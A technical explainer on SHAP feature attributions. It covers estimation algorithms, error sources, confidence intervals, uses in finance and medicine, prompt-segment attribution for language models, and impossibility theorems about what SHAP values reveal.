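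Enouen and Liu trace this least-squares form of the Shapley value to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Lundberg and Lee used it to reduce the number of model runs, because each evaluated coalition helps estimate every feature's value. They tested the idea on one input to each of two decision trees, repeating every estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than estimating each feature separately by sampling for the same accuracy, especially when they added a lasso penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero. One of the trees used only 3 of its 100 features, which suits such a penalty. On a medical model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues later found that the penalty didn't help.

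### Linear models

For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, no sampling is necessary, because the marginal SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Janzing and colleagues used this formula as their benchmark. The base value is the mean prediction, $b+\sum_jw_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 corollary gives the intercept $b$ instead, which breaks local accuracy unless $\sum_jw_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ is zero. For example, if $f(x)=10+2x$ and $x$ has a mean of 3, the prediction at $x=5$ is 20 and the SHAP value is 2(5 − 3) = 4. Adding the SHAP value to the mean prediction of 16 gives 20, but adding it to the intercept gives 14. The 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues defines the base value correctly.

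Some software also offers conditional values for linear models. *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations)*, a page in the manual for the Python toolbox PiML, describes an option that uses a subsample of the data to estimate how the features depend on one another.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, an algorithm can compute the values for each tree separately and add them.

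*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* introduced TreeSHAP in 2017. The algorithm defines a value for each coalition by following the input down the tree. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that the input takes. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went down it. To avoid the exponential time of doing this separately for every coalition, TreeSHAP sends all coalitions down the tree at once and records what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It keeps separate records for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size.

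The algorithm's running time is $O(TLD^2)$, so it grows at most in proportion to the number of trees $T$, the number of leaves per tree $L$ and the square of the depth $D$. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, $TLD^2$ is about 2.3 million, however many columns the data have. Lundberg and colleagues checked the algorithm against a brute-force calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

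They also estimated how long sampling would have taken for their model of chronic kidney disease, which had 333 features. Unlike TreeSHAP, sampling gives values that vary between runs, and they wanted the standard deviation between runs to stay below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect. Meeting that limit would have taken almost two days of processor time for the explanations in their paper, and more than three years for the joint effects of pairs of features.

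An older shortcut, the Saabas method, follows only the input's path through the tree and credits the change in average output at each split to the feature tested. Suppose a tree returns 1 if a patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise, each symptom is independently present in half of all patients, and the tree tests fever first. For a patient with both, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the fever test and to 1 after the cough test. Fever therefore gets 0.25 and cough gets 0.5, although both affect the output in the same way. TreeSHAP averages over both orders and gives each symptom 0.375.

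The version described so far is path-dependent TreeSHAP. The other version, interventional TreeSHAP, replaces the branch shares with background cases and computes marginal SHAP values. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this version is fast too. For one input and one background case, a leaf is reachable only if certain features have the input's values and certain others have the background case's values. If there are $a$ features of the former kind and $b$ of the latter, a leaf with output $v_l$ adds

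$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,v_l\quad\text{to each of the } a \text{ features and}\quad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,v_l\quad\text{to each of the } b.$$

For the original sickness score, with a symptom-free person as the background case, this method gives fever the same value as before. The leaf for both symptoms has output 2 and gives each symptom +1. The leaf for fever alone has output 5 and gives +2.5 to fever and −2.5 to cough. The leaf for cough alone also has output 5 and gives −2.5 to fever and +2.5 to cough. Fever's total is therefore 1 + 2.5 − 2.5 = +1. With $R$ background cases, the running time is $O(TRL)$.

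Path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to estimate conditional SHAP values but does so only partly. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out the method's hidden assumption that, when a test concerns an absent feature, the branch shares can ignore what the known features reveal about it. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), its values also depend on the internal layout of the trees, whereas interventional values depend only on the model's output for each input.

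Two small trees make the difference visible. Take 100 training cases with two yes/no features. In 45 cases both are 1, in 45 both are 0, and the remaining 10 are split evenly between the two mixed combinations. One tree tests only $x_1$ and returns it. The other tests $x_2$ and then $x_1$ on both branches, and it too returns $x_1$, so the trees agree on every possible input. For the input (1, 1), the SHAP values are:

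| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests only $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests $x_2$ first | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact conditional SHAP, either tree | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The path-dependent version gives marginal SHAP values for one tree and conditional ones for the other. In a large ensemble with both kinds of tree, it can give a mixture that matches neither definition.

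Later work has mostly focused on speed. GPUTreeShap runs the calculation in parallel on graphics processors, FastTreeShap stores intermediate results for reuse, and *Linear TreeShap* (2022) uses polynomial arithmetic to compute exact values in linear time without extra memory.

### Neural networks

A neural network chains together many simple operations. Deep SHAP finds SHAP values for each operation and combines them into approximate values for the whole network. For each operation and each of its inputs, the algorithm computes a multiplier,

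$$m=\frac{\phi}{x-\mathbb{E}[x]},$$

which is the SHAP value of that input within the operation, per unit of its distance from the reference. As in the chain rule of calculus, the algorithm multiplies these numbers along each path through the network and adds up the paths. It then multiplies the result for each feature by the feature's own distance from its reference.

This works well when the SHAP values of the small pieces are easy to find. For example, if an operation returns the larger of two inputs, and the inputs are 5 and 4 with references of 0, their Shapley shares are 3 and 2. Lundberg and Lee give a method that computes such shares for $M$ inputs in time proportional to $M^2$. The original DeepLIFT rules didn't handle operations like this well.

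The combined result is an approximation because a multiplier treats a curved or kinked operation as a straight line. Suppose a unit outputs $x_1+x_2-1$ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, with an input of (2, 1) and a reference of (0, 0). The exact SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5. From the reference to the input, the sum rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and the output rises by 2, so Deep SHAP uses a multiplier of 2/3 and assigns the features 4/3 and 2/3. This unit is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's description of Deep SHAP as exact for networks of linear layers and such units (called ReLUs) with one fixed reference.

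### Training a model to output the values

All the methods so far start again with each new prediction. An amortised estimator puts most of the work into a training phase. FastSHAP, published by Jethani and colleagues in 2022, trains a second network that takes an input and returns all its SHAP values. Enouen and Liu write its training goal as

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

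where the coalitions $S$ follow the Kernel SHAP weights and $v_x(S)$ is measured from the base value. It is the same regression as in Kernel SHAP, except that one network has to fit all inputs at once. Afterwards, an explanation takes a single pass through the network. The price is an error that no amount of extra sampling removes at that stage, and which may be larger for inputs unlike those in training.

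Enouen and Liu's method, InstaSHAP, trains a generalized additive model with randomly masked features, so that the model's separate curves are the SHAP values. These values describe another model correctly only as far as an additive model can imitate it.

### When exact computation is feasible

Lundberg and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Vidal and Ferry (2026) caution in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hardness alone doesn't make practical cases unsolvable. TreeSHAP shows that the problem is not NP-hard for trees, at least with the value functions it uses.

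Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for any model whose mean prediction is hard to compute. By local accuracy, SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction, so a fast exact method for SHAP values would also give the mean quickly. For a linear model, the mean is easy to compute because it equals the prediction at the average input. But consider a model that returns 1 when a weighted sum of $M$ yes/no features passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, with all combinations of the features equally likely. Its mean prediction is the share of the $2^M$ combinations that pass, and nobody knows a fast way to count them exactly for arbitrary weights. Exact SHAP values can therefore be impractical to compute even for a model this simple.

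### What the library runs by default

Many analysts never choose an estimator. According to its documentation, the main function of the SHAP library for Python defaults to "auto", which picks an algorithm to suit the model and the masker, the component that fills in absent features. The other options are permutation, partition, tree, linear, deep, exact and additive. Kernel SHAP, the estimator from the 2017 paper, is not among them, so a study that used the main function and reports only "we computed SHAP values" probably did not use it.

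The default method for tree models has also changed. Lundberg and colleagues described path-dependent TreeSHAP as the default in 2019, but according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, the default was interventional TreeSHAP by 2023. Two studies that relied on the default may therefore have computed different quantities.

### Where the random error comes from

SHAP values for a fixed model can vary with the coalitions or feature orders sampled and with the background cases chosen. Averages over many predictions can also vary with which cases are explained. Retraining the model adds further variation.

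In the waiting room example, a single pass of permutation sampling had a standard deviation of 2.5 for fever. That is a variance of 6.25, of which 4 comes from the random order and 2.25 from the random choice of background person. An exact method such as TreeSHAP removes only the variance from the order, because fever's exact SHAP value still depends on the background person: it is +1, 0, −3 or 0. With 100 randomly drawn background people, the exact method therefore has a standard error of √(2.25/100) = 0.15.

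This second error is easy to overlook because TreeSHAP gives identical values each time an analyst reruns it with the same background sample, and those values always add up to the prediction. The analyst can see the error only by drawing a new background sample and comparing the results. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases in their experiments to keep the error low.

The third error arises when analysts average SHAP values over a sample of predictions. They often summarize a feature's importance by its mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of its SHAP values regardless of sign. In the waiting room, fever's SHAP value is −0.5 for people with both symptoms, +1.5 for those with fever only, +0.5 for those with cough only and −1.5 for those with neither. The mean absolute value is 1. An estimate of this mean from 100 randomly chosen patients has a standard error of 0.05, even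 if every individual SHAP value is exact.

### Confidence intervals for averaged SHAP values

The calculation is straightforward there because the sickness score is a known function. But researchers often want to know how much a feature matters for the real outcome, such as the illness itself. That depends on the true average outcome for each input, $\mu_0(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, which nobody knows. A fitted model only approximates this function, and the model's errors carry over into the SHAP values.

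Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for $\theta_p=\mathbb{E}|\phi_a(X)|^p$, where $\phi_a(x)$ is the marginal SHAP value of feature $a$ under $\mu_0$. Setting $p=1$ gives the mean absolute SHAP value and $p=2$ the mean squared one. Simply averaging the SHAP values of a fitted model doesn't give a valid interval, because the bias from fitting normally shrinks too slowly as the sample grows.

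Their remedy is to add two correction terms. For two independent observations, $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$, they compute

$$|\phi(X)|^p+\gamma(X)\bigl\{\psi(X,X';\mu)-\phi(X)\bigr\}+\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\mu(X')\bigr\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the fitted model and $\phi$ is an estimate of the SHAP values. The term $\psi(X,X';\mu)$ is the SHAP value for $X$ with $X'$ as the only background case, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are weights, also estimated from data. The middle term corrects errors in $\phi$, and the last term uses the actual outcome $Y'$ to correct errors in $\mu$. With the right weights, small errors in any of the estimated parts cancel to first order. Averaging over all pairs of observations gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ that is approximately normal in large samples. Its 95% interval is $\hat\theta\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation and $n$ is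 the number of observations.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, where the SHAP values of a weak feature cluster. For $p=1$, Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$ and let $\beta$ grow with the sample size, so that the approximation error vanishes fast enough not to distort the interval.

The guarantee requires that any combination of one case's values for some features with another case's values for the rest can occur in the population. This condition generally fails if one column is a copy of another or is computed from other columns, a situation that also causes trouble for marginal SHAP. A feature with no effect on the outcome is also a problem, because $\sigma$ is then zero and the normal approximation breaks down. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for $\hat\sigma$, which keeps the interval valid but can make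 it too wide for features with weak effects.

Their simulation tested a related method that learns the SHAP values themselves with the same kind of correction. With five features and six random repetitions, the corrected method's mean squared error fell from 0.681 with 500 observations to 0.141 with 20,000. An uncorrected method's error fell from 1.745 to 0.288. Part of the difference between the methods may arise because the uncorrected method fitted each of its two stages on only half the data, while the corrected method used all the data for both. The simulation did not check how often the confidence intervals contain the true value, so only the mathematical proof for large samples supports them so far.

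## Where SHAP is used, and why it spread

Fast tree algorithms let an analyst compute SHAP values for every loan in a portfolio, and banks are among the method's best-documented users. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which UK financial institutions used feature importance and SHAP more widely than any other explanation method. Such a survey shows that firms have the tool, but not whether anyone acts on the values or whether the values are right.

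According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), lenders and anti-money-laundering teams use SHAP to show why a score went up or down. Some institutions are also experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers. *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes SHAP explanations as effective but too slow and expensive for commercial use on large portfolios. In the case study, Nvidia, which sells graphics processors, claims that they cut the time for a whole portfolio from days to minutes.

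### What supervisors say about it

Supervisors are interested in SHAP but wary of it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list it among the techniques that can help explain a model after training, but give five limitations of these techniques. The explanations may not match what the model did, may change drastically after a small change in the input, and may not hold for a wider population. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading explanation can look plausible.

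They also summarise 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. One option in the guidance is to let insurers use a complex model only alongside a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tool's limits. Another is to choose a simpler model when the risks are high or the tools fall short.

The same guidance gives the example of an insurer using SHAP to tell a customer what influenced a premium: 40% driving history, 30% vehicle type and 20% location. SHAP values aren't percentages, and converting them can remove the most useful part, which is whether each factor raised or lowered the premium. Suppose the average premium is 400 euros and a driver pays 440, with SHAP values of +40 for driving history, −30 for the vehicle, +20 for location and +10 for everything else. Without their signs, these values make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total.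 The customer couldn't tell from these percentages that the vehicle lowered the premium.

In February 2026, Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University speaking in a personal capacity, gave a talk on SHAP to a book club of US insurance regulators. In his slides, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (2026), Sheh classes SHAP as a "post-hoc rationalization", an explanation that fits a model's observed behaviour without claiming to reflect how the model reached its output. A SHAP explanation justifies one output and doesn't tell a regulator what would happen if the input changed slightly. SHAP may also query a model on impossible inputs, and Sheh gives the example of a one-year-old who is six feet tall.

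Sheh wrongly states in the slides that the formula gives more weight to larger teams of features. In his own example of three people paddling a kayak, joining an empty kayak and joining the other two both have a weight of 1/3. This mistake doesn't affect his main advice, which is that regulators should decide what they need an explanation for and then check whether SHAP can provide it.

### Counts in published research

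Reviews of published studies give firmer numbers, but these depend heavily on which studies the reviewers started with. Four medical reviews started with the machine-learning studies on a topic and counted how many explained their models. The reviews are *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*.

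| Topic | Studies | With any explanation method | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lifestyle data | 65 | 22 | 21 |
| Palliative care | 121 | 61 | 9 |
| Kidney disease | 169 | 16 | 7 |
| Brain tumours in MRI scans | 213 | 40 | at least 4 |

The lifestyle studies that explained their models almost always used SHAP. In palliative care, 45 studies used feature-importance rankings and only 9 used SHAP. Across all four reviews, SHAP appears in at least 41 of 568 studies, or about 7%. The share is low mainly because most of the studies didn't explain their models at all.

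The share is much higher when reviewers select papers for their use of explanations. *Explainable AI in healthcare* counts about 21 SHAP studies out of 36. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies that tested explanations on users. SHAP is again the most common method, with 17 studies. Grad-CAM, which uses a neural network's gradients to highlight regions of an image, is second with 7.

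The search terms can also inflate the count. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that 39 of 56 scientific papers with explanation methods used SHAP, but "SHAP" was one of three alternative terms in the database search. A paper could therefore enter the sample because its abstract mentioned SHAP, but not because it mentioned LIME.

In finance, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Mohsin and Nasim, 2025) names attention mechanisms, feature importance and SHAP as the most common methods. Its search terms included SHAP and several rival methods. From papers with at least 50 citations, Mohsin and Nasim chose the 30 they considered most influential and relevant, some of which are older than SHAP. This selection makes the review a poor guide to current practice. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of models that predict whether start-ups will succeed, calls SHAP the new mainstream technique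 but adds that many studies still use the older importance scores built into tree models.

All these reviews count what researchers put in their papers. They cannot show how many hospitals or banks use SHAP in daily work.

### What counts as a feature

In tabular data, a feature is usually a column. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes a study by Yang and colleagues of 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections. The study's model used 28 clinical features, and the most influential by SHAP value were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium level. A clinician can at least tell what each of these columns records.

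A single pixel means little by itself, so analysts often group an image's pixels into regions, like the four blocks of a picture in van Batenburg's thesis. Sometimes a feature isn't part of the image at all. One of the brain-tumour studies combined a neural network, a statistical method that compresses data and an ensemble of decision trees, and used SHAP to explain the result. In such a system, the network turns a scan into a long list of numbers, the statistical method shortens it, and the trees use the shorter list to classify the scan. If the analyst applies SHAP to the trees, each feature is one of the compressed numbers, which a doctor can't point to on the scan. Partly for this reason, SHAP is more common for tables than for images. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that medical researchers mostly used Grad-CAM for images, SHAP and LIME for tables, and attention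 (the weights a network gives to parts of its input) for text and genetic sequences.

In text, a feature can be a whole word or a token, which may be only part of a word. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing method called TokenSHAP. It deletes different sets of tokens from a prompt, runs the language model on each shortened version and measures how closely the new answers resemble the original. If deleting "sort" from a programming request produces code that no longer sorts, "sort" gets a high score. A related method, SyntaxSHAP, uses the sentence's grammar to keep phrases such as "descending order" together.

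In a time series, a feature can be a single reading or a stretch of readings. Single readings are a problem for marginal SHAP because neighbouring readings are usually similar. If a patient's hourly temperatures are 39.0, 39.1 and 39.2 degrees, replacing only the middle one with another patient's 36.5 creates a sudden drop and recovery that hardly any real patient would have. Financial forecasters often use attention instead. Mohsin and Nasim review, for example, a 2017 forecasting network by Qin and colleagues that weights both the input variables and the time steps.

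### Prompt segments and FeatureSHAP

Developers who write prompts think in requirements rather than tokens, so a coloured map of 200 tokens tells them little. Vitale and colleagues therefore built FeatureSHAP, published in December 2025, which gives credit to whole segments of a prompt or a program. It has three parts:

1. A splitter divides the input into segments. For written requests, a second language model marks the segments and must copy the text exactly. For code, a parser separates the function's header from its main statements.
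2. A modifier deletes some of the segments, and the model runs again on the rest.
3. A comparator scores the new output from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the original output. Vitale and colleagues use CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow, for code and BERTScore, which compares meaning, for text.

The value function is thus

$$v(S)=s\bigl(M(i),\,M(i_S)\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the language model, $i$ the full input, $i_S$ the input with only the segments in $S$, and $s$ the similarity score. The calculation needs no background data because it deletes absent segments instead of replacing them. Grouping also saves work: 200 tokens have $2^{200}$ possible subsets, but 8 segments have only 256.

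The resulting scores are scaled to sum to 1. In one example, a language model summarised a function that creates a cloud-computing instance. The function's header got 45.53% of the credit, and a line that stores the name of the operation got 0%. These percentages describe what kept the summary similar to the original one, but don't show whether the summary is correct.

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on four language models by adding an irrelevant segment to each prompt, such as a nonsense sentence about zebras. They kept only the cases where the output stayed identical, so a good method should give the added segment almost no credit. FeatureSHAP gave it between 0.010 and 0.049 on average, depending on the model and task, and the median was always 0. Random scoring gave it between 0.161 and 0.194.

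In a harder version, the extra segment came from another prompt in the same collection, and FeatureSHAP's averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.035. Vitale and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, assign the credit by reading the prompt and the output. Its averages were similar, from 0.014 to 0.031, and were lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight comparisons. But a statistical test on the individual cases favoured FeatureSHAP in six of the eight. FeatureSHAP more often gave the irrelevant segment no credit at all, though it occasionally gave it a lot.

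The selection of cases makes this test easier than it looks. Of the 1,140 code-generation prompts, only 127 to 395 per model passed the filter in the nonsense-sentence test. About 13% of the prompts were excluded because they had too many segments, and most of the other excluded prompts because the nonsense sentence changed the output. The filter also means that the result of one comparison is known in advance, since deleting only the nonsense sentence restores the original prompt, which gives the same output. A full Shapley calculation includes many other comparisons, but the paper refers to exact scores in one place and a sampling ratio of 0 in another, so it is unclear how many combinations the method tried. Vitale and colleagues also acknowledge that giving little credit to irrelevant text is not enough to show that the credit for the rest is correct.

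They then showed six explanations to 37 people familiar with AI coding tools. About 70% were doctoral or master's students, and 19% worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Participants rated faithfulness by saying whether they agreed that the highlighted parts were the most important. They had no way of knowing what the model had relied on, so their answers show only whether the explanations seemed reasonable. The study also had no comparison group without highlights, so it can't show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

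### From single predictions to a ranking

Although SHAP explains single predictions, many researchers use it mainly to rank features over a whole data set. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies with some kind of explanation. SHAP was the most common method, but most of the explanations ranked features overall rather than interpreting a single patient's risk.

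The usual ranking score is the mean absolute SHAP value,

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|,$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for case $i$ and $m$ is the number of cases. Without the absolute values, positive and negative effects would cancel. Fever's SHAP values in the waiting room, for instance, average to 0, although their mean absolute value is 1.

Removing the signs also removes the direction of the effect. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that a feature can rank first and still have no overall direction. Suppose a model adds 4 points to a patient's risk score if their temperature is a degree too high or a degree too low, and 2 points if they have a cough. A quarter of patients are too hot, a quarter are too cold, and half of the patients at each temperature have a cough. The SHAP value of temperature is then +2 or −2, and that of cough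 is +1 or −1. Temperature ranks as twice as important as cough, but a higher temperature does not always mean a higher risk.

Kim and colleagues propose reporting more than the ranking. To build their φ-table, they take the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fit a linear model to the original model's predictions. The table lists each feature's coefficient with a confidence interval, how well the linear model fits, and how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled. In the temperature example, cough would get a positive coefficient and temperature a coefficient of zero. The linear model would account for only 20% of the variance in the predictions, so the coefficients would leave out most of what the original model does. The confidence intervals also need some caution, because they don't account for the analyst's use of the same cases to choose the features.

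Ranking features by their mean absolute SHAP value can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If a rare allergy affects 1% of patients and adds 10 points to their risk score, its SHAP value is +9.9 for them and −0.1 for everyone else. The mean absolute value is about 0.2, so a feature that raises or lowers every patient's score by half a point would rank higher.

A high SHAP rank doesn't mean a feature makes the model more accurate. Permutation importance, a common alternative, shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops. If a model has learned to rely on a column of random numbers, that column can have large SHAP values even though shuffling it doesn't reduce performance on new data. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* found that many studies reported "feature importance" without stating which kind of importance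 they meant.

The standard plots of SHAP values keep different amounts of this information. A waterfall plot shows one prediction. In an insurance example from Sheh's slides, one bar shows that a driver's age of 25 adds 0.279 to the model's output. A bar plot shows only the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature. A beeswarm plot has a row for each feature and a dot for each case, placed by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. For the temperature model, a beeswarm plot would show that both high and low temperatures raise the predicted risk, which a bar plot would hide.

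But a beeswarm plot doesn't show how features interact. In the waiting-room example, it would put some patients with a fever at −0.5 and others at +1.5 without showing that the difference depends on whether they have a cough. A scatter plot of fever's SHAP values, coloured by cough, would show this, though an analyst may need many such plots to cover every pair of features. In the lifestyle studies, beeswarm and bar plots were the most common, usually with 20 features.

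### Why SHAP became popular

SHAP spread largely because it is convenient. The general-purpose estimators need only a model's outputs, so they work for almost any kind of model, including a commercial one whose internal workings are secret. TreeSHAP is fast for the tree ensembles that many analysts use on tabular data. A free library computes the values and draws the plots, so an analyst can add an explanation to a paper with little extra work. These are good reasons to try SHAP, but they don't show that its values answer the analyst's question.

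Local accuracy and the uniqueness theorem guarantee less about an explanation's truth than they seem to. Local accuracy requires the SHAP values to add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. This makes an explanation look complete, but assigning the whole difference to the first column would also add up. The theorem rules out such arbitrary splits for a given value function, but it doesn't show that the resulting division is what a doctor or a loan applicant needs to know.

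Researchers often cite SHAP's theory and its practical advantages together. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* attributes SHAP's popularity to its "solid theoretical foundation" and its ability to work with any model. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* mentions the theory, the speed of TreeSHAP and the beeswarm plot, then suggests that the plot can help clinicians find targets for intervention, although one of its example features, birth weight, can't be changed after birth. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* is more careful about a study in which SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium as an important predictor of a severe gallbladder condition. It warns against calling this a newly discovered risk factor, because the low levels might reflect how ill the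 patients already were.

Wide use is not evidence that SHAP values are valid. A researcher who chooses SHAP because other papers in the field use it adds to its use without testing the method. The kidney-disease review similarly notes that including SHAP in the studies it covers doesn't establish that the explanations are stable, clinically meaningful or useful for decisions.

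## Proofs about what SHAP values can reveal of a model

In the sickness score, fever got a SHAP value of +1 although removing it would have raised the patient's score. A positive SHAP value therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will raise the prediction. People often assume it does, and they also take a value of zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. One case doesn't show whether the problem is rare or general, and several researchers have used proofs to look for an answer.

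### A theorem about the direction of change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies a user who wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes a little and the others stay the same. It considers two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where the user needs to know whether to increase or decrease a feature to get a better outcome, such as a larger loan. The second is finding spurious features, where the user checks whether the output responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

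The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the offer rises with income near this applicant's income, or that it falls. If "rises" is the null hypothesis, specificity is the probability that the user accepts it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the offer falls. Bilodeau and colleagues define each as the lowest such probability over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

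A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. A user who always answers "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Guessing of this kind always gives a sum of 1, and the theorem is that no rule for interpreting the attribution can do better:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

This applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

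Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the copied-feature example, linearity would give the full 0.5 to the column the model uses, but conditional SHAP gives half of it to the copy. Conditional SHAP still isn't safe, because it equals marginal SHAP whenever the features are independent.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the input. A yes/no feature such as fever doesn't meet this condition, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem also assumes that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a single training case a little outside it is enough.

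The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for each hypothesis, models that match the hypothesis near the input and follow other straight-line segments elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

### How opposite models get the same SHAP value

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, whose SHAP value is

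$$\phi(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The first term depends only on the model's output at the input, while the second depends on its outputs wherever the background data lie, which may be far from that input.

Suppose a model offers loans on the basis of income alone. An applicant earns 30,000 euros and gets an offer of 10,000. Half of the people in the background data also earn 30,000, and the other half earn 60,000. The applicant's SHAP value then depends on what the model offers the higher earners:

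| Offer at an income of 60,000 | Average offer | Applicant's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,000 | +4,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 18,000 | 14,000 | −4,000 |

Nothing in the table depends on whether the offer rises, falls or stays level just above and below 30,000. A model can have any of these three SHAP values whether a small raise would increase the offer or reduce it.

The general proof uses the same construction. Bilodeau and colleagues take a model that depends on only one of its features, so that completeness and linearity fix this feature's attribution at the difference above. They keep the model unchanged near the input and alter it further away until the attribution reaches a chosen value. They can therefore build a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, and any rule must give the same result for both. A rule that outputs "falls" with probability $\tau$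 has specificity at most $1-\tau$ and sensitivity at most $\tau$, which gives the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any short summary of a complicated model must be the same for some models that differ. Their result is stronger because the models that share SHAP values differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

A gradient, which is the model's slope at the input, always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. SHAP can fail to show this because it also depends on background cases far from the input. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too, since the model may change direction just beyond the input.

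Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials as an example of how people use these values. The study interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. An eligibility criterion is normally either applied or dropped, so the theorem may not cover this case. But a yes/no feature can also have a Shapley value of zero despite having a large effect, as an example later in this section shows.

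### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem allows for the worst model in a class, which a user may never encounter. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the attribution's sign misleads in a very simple class, the curves $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at the input $x=1$. The exponent $n$ is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that if the background average of $X^n$ is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

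For example, let $n=2$ and let the background values be −0.8 and 0.8, equally often. The slope at 1 is $2a-1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. The SHAP value is $0.36a-1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above about 2.8. When $a$ is between these two values, the output is rising but the SHAP value is negative. This happens in about 31% of the models.

The proposition omits a condition needed for its printed range. The range holds if the background values average zero, as they do here. If they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average of $X^2$ is 0.58, which is within the stated limits, but the sign is wrong in only about 3% of the models. The sign can therefore be a poor or a fairly good guide to the slope, depending on the background data.

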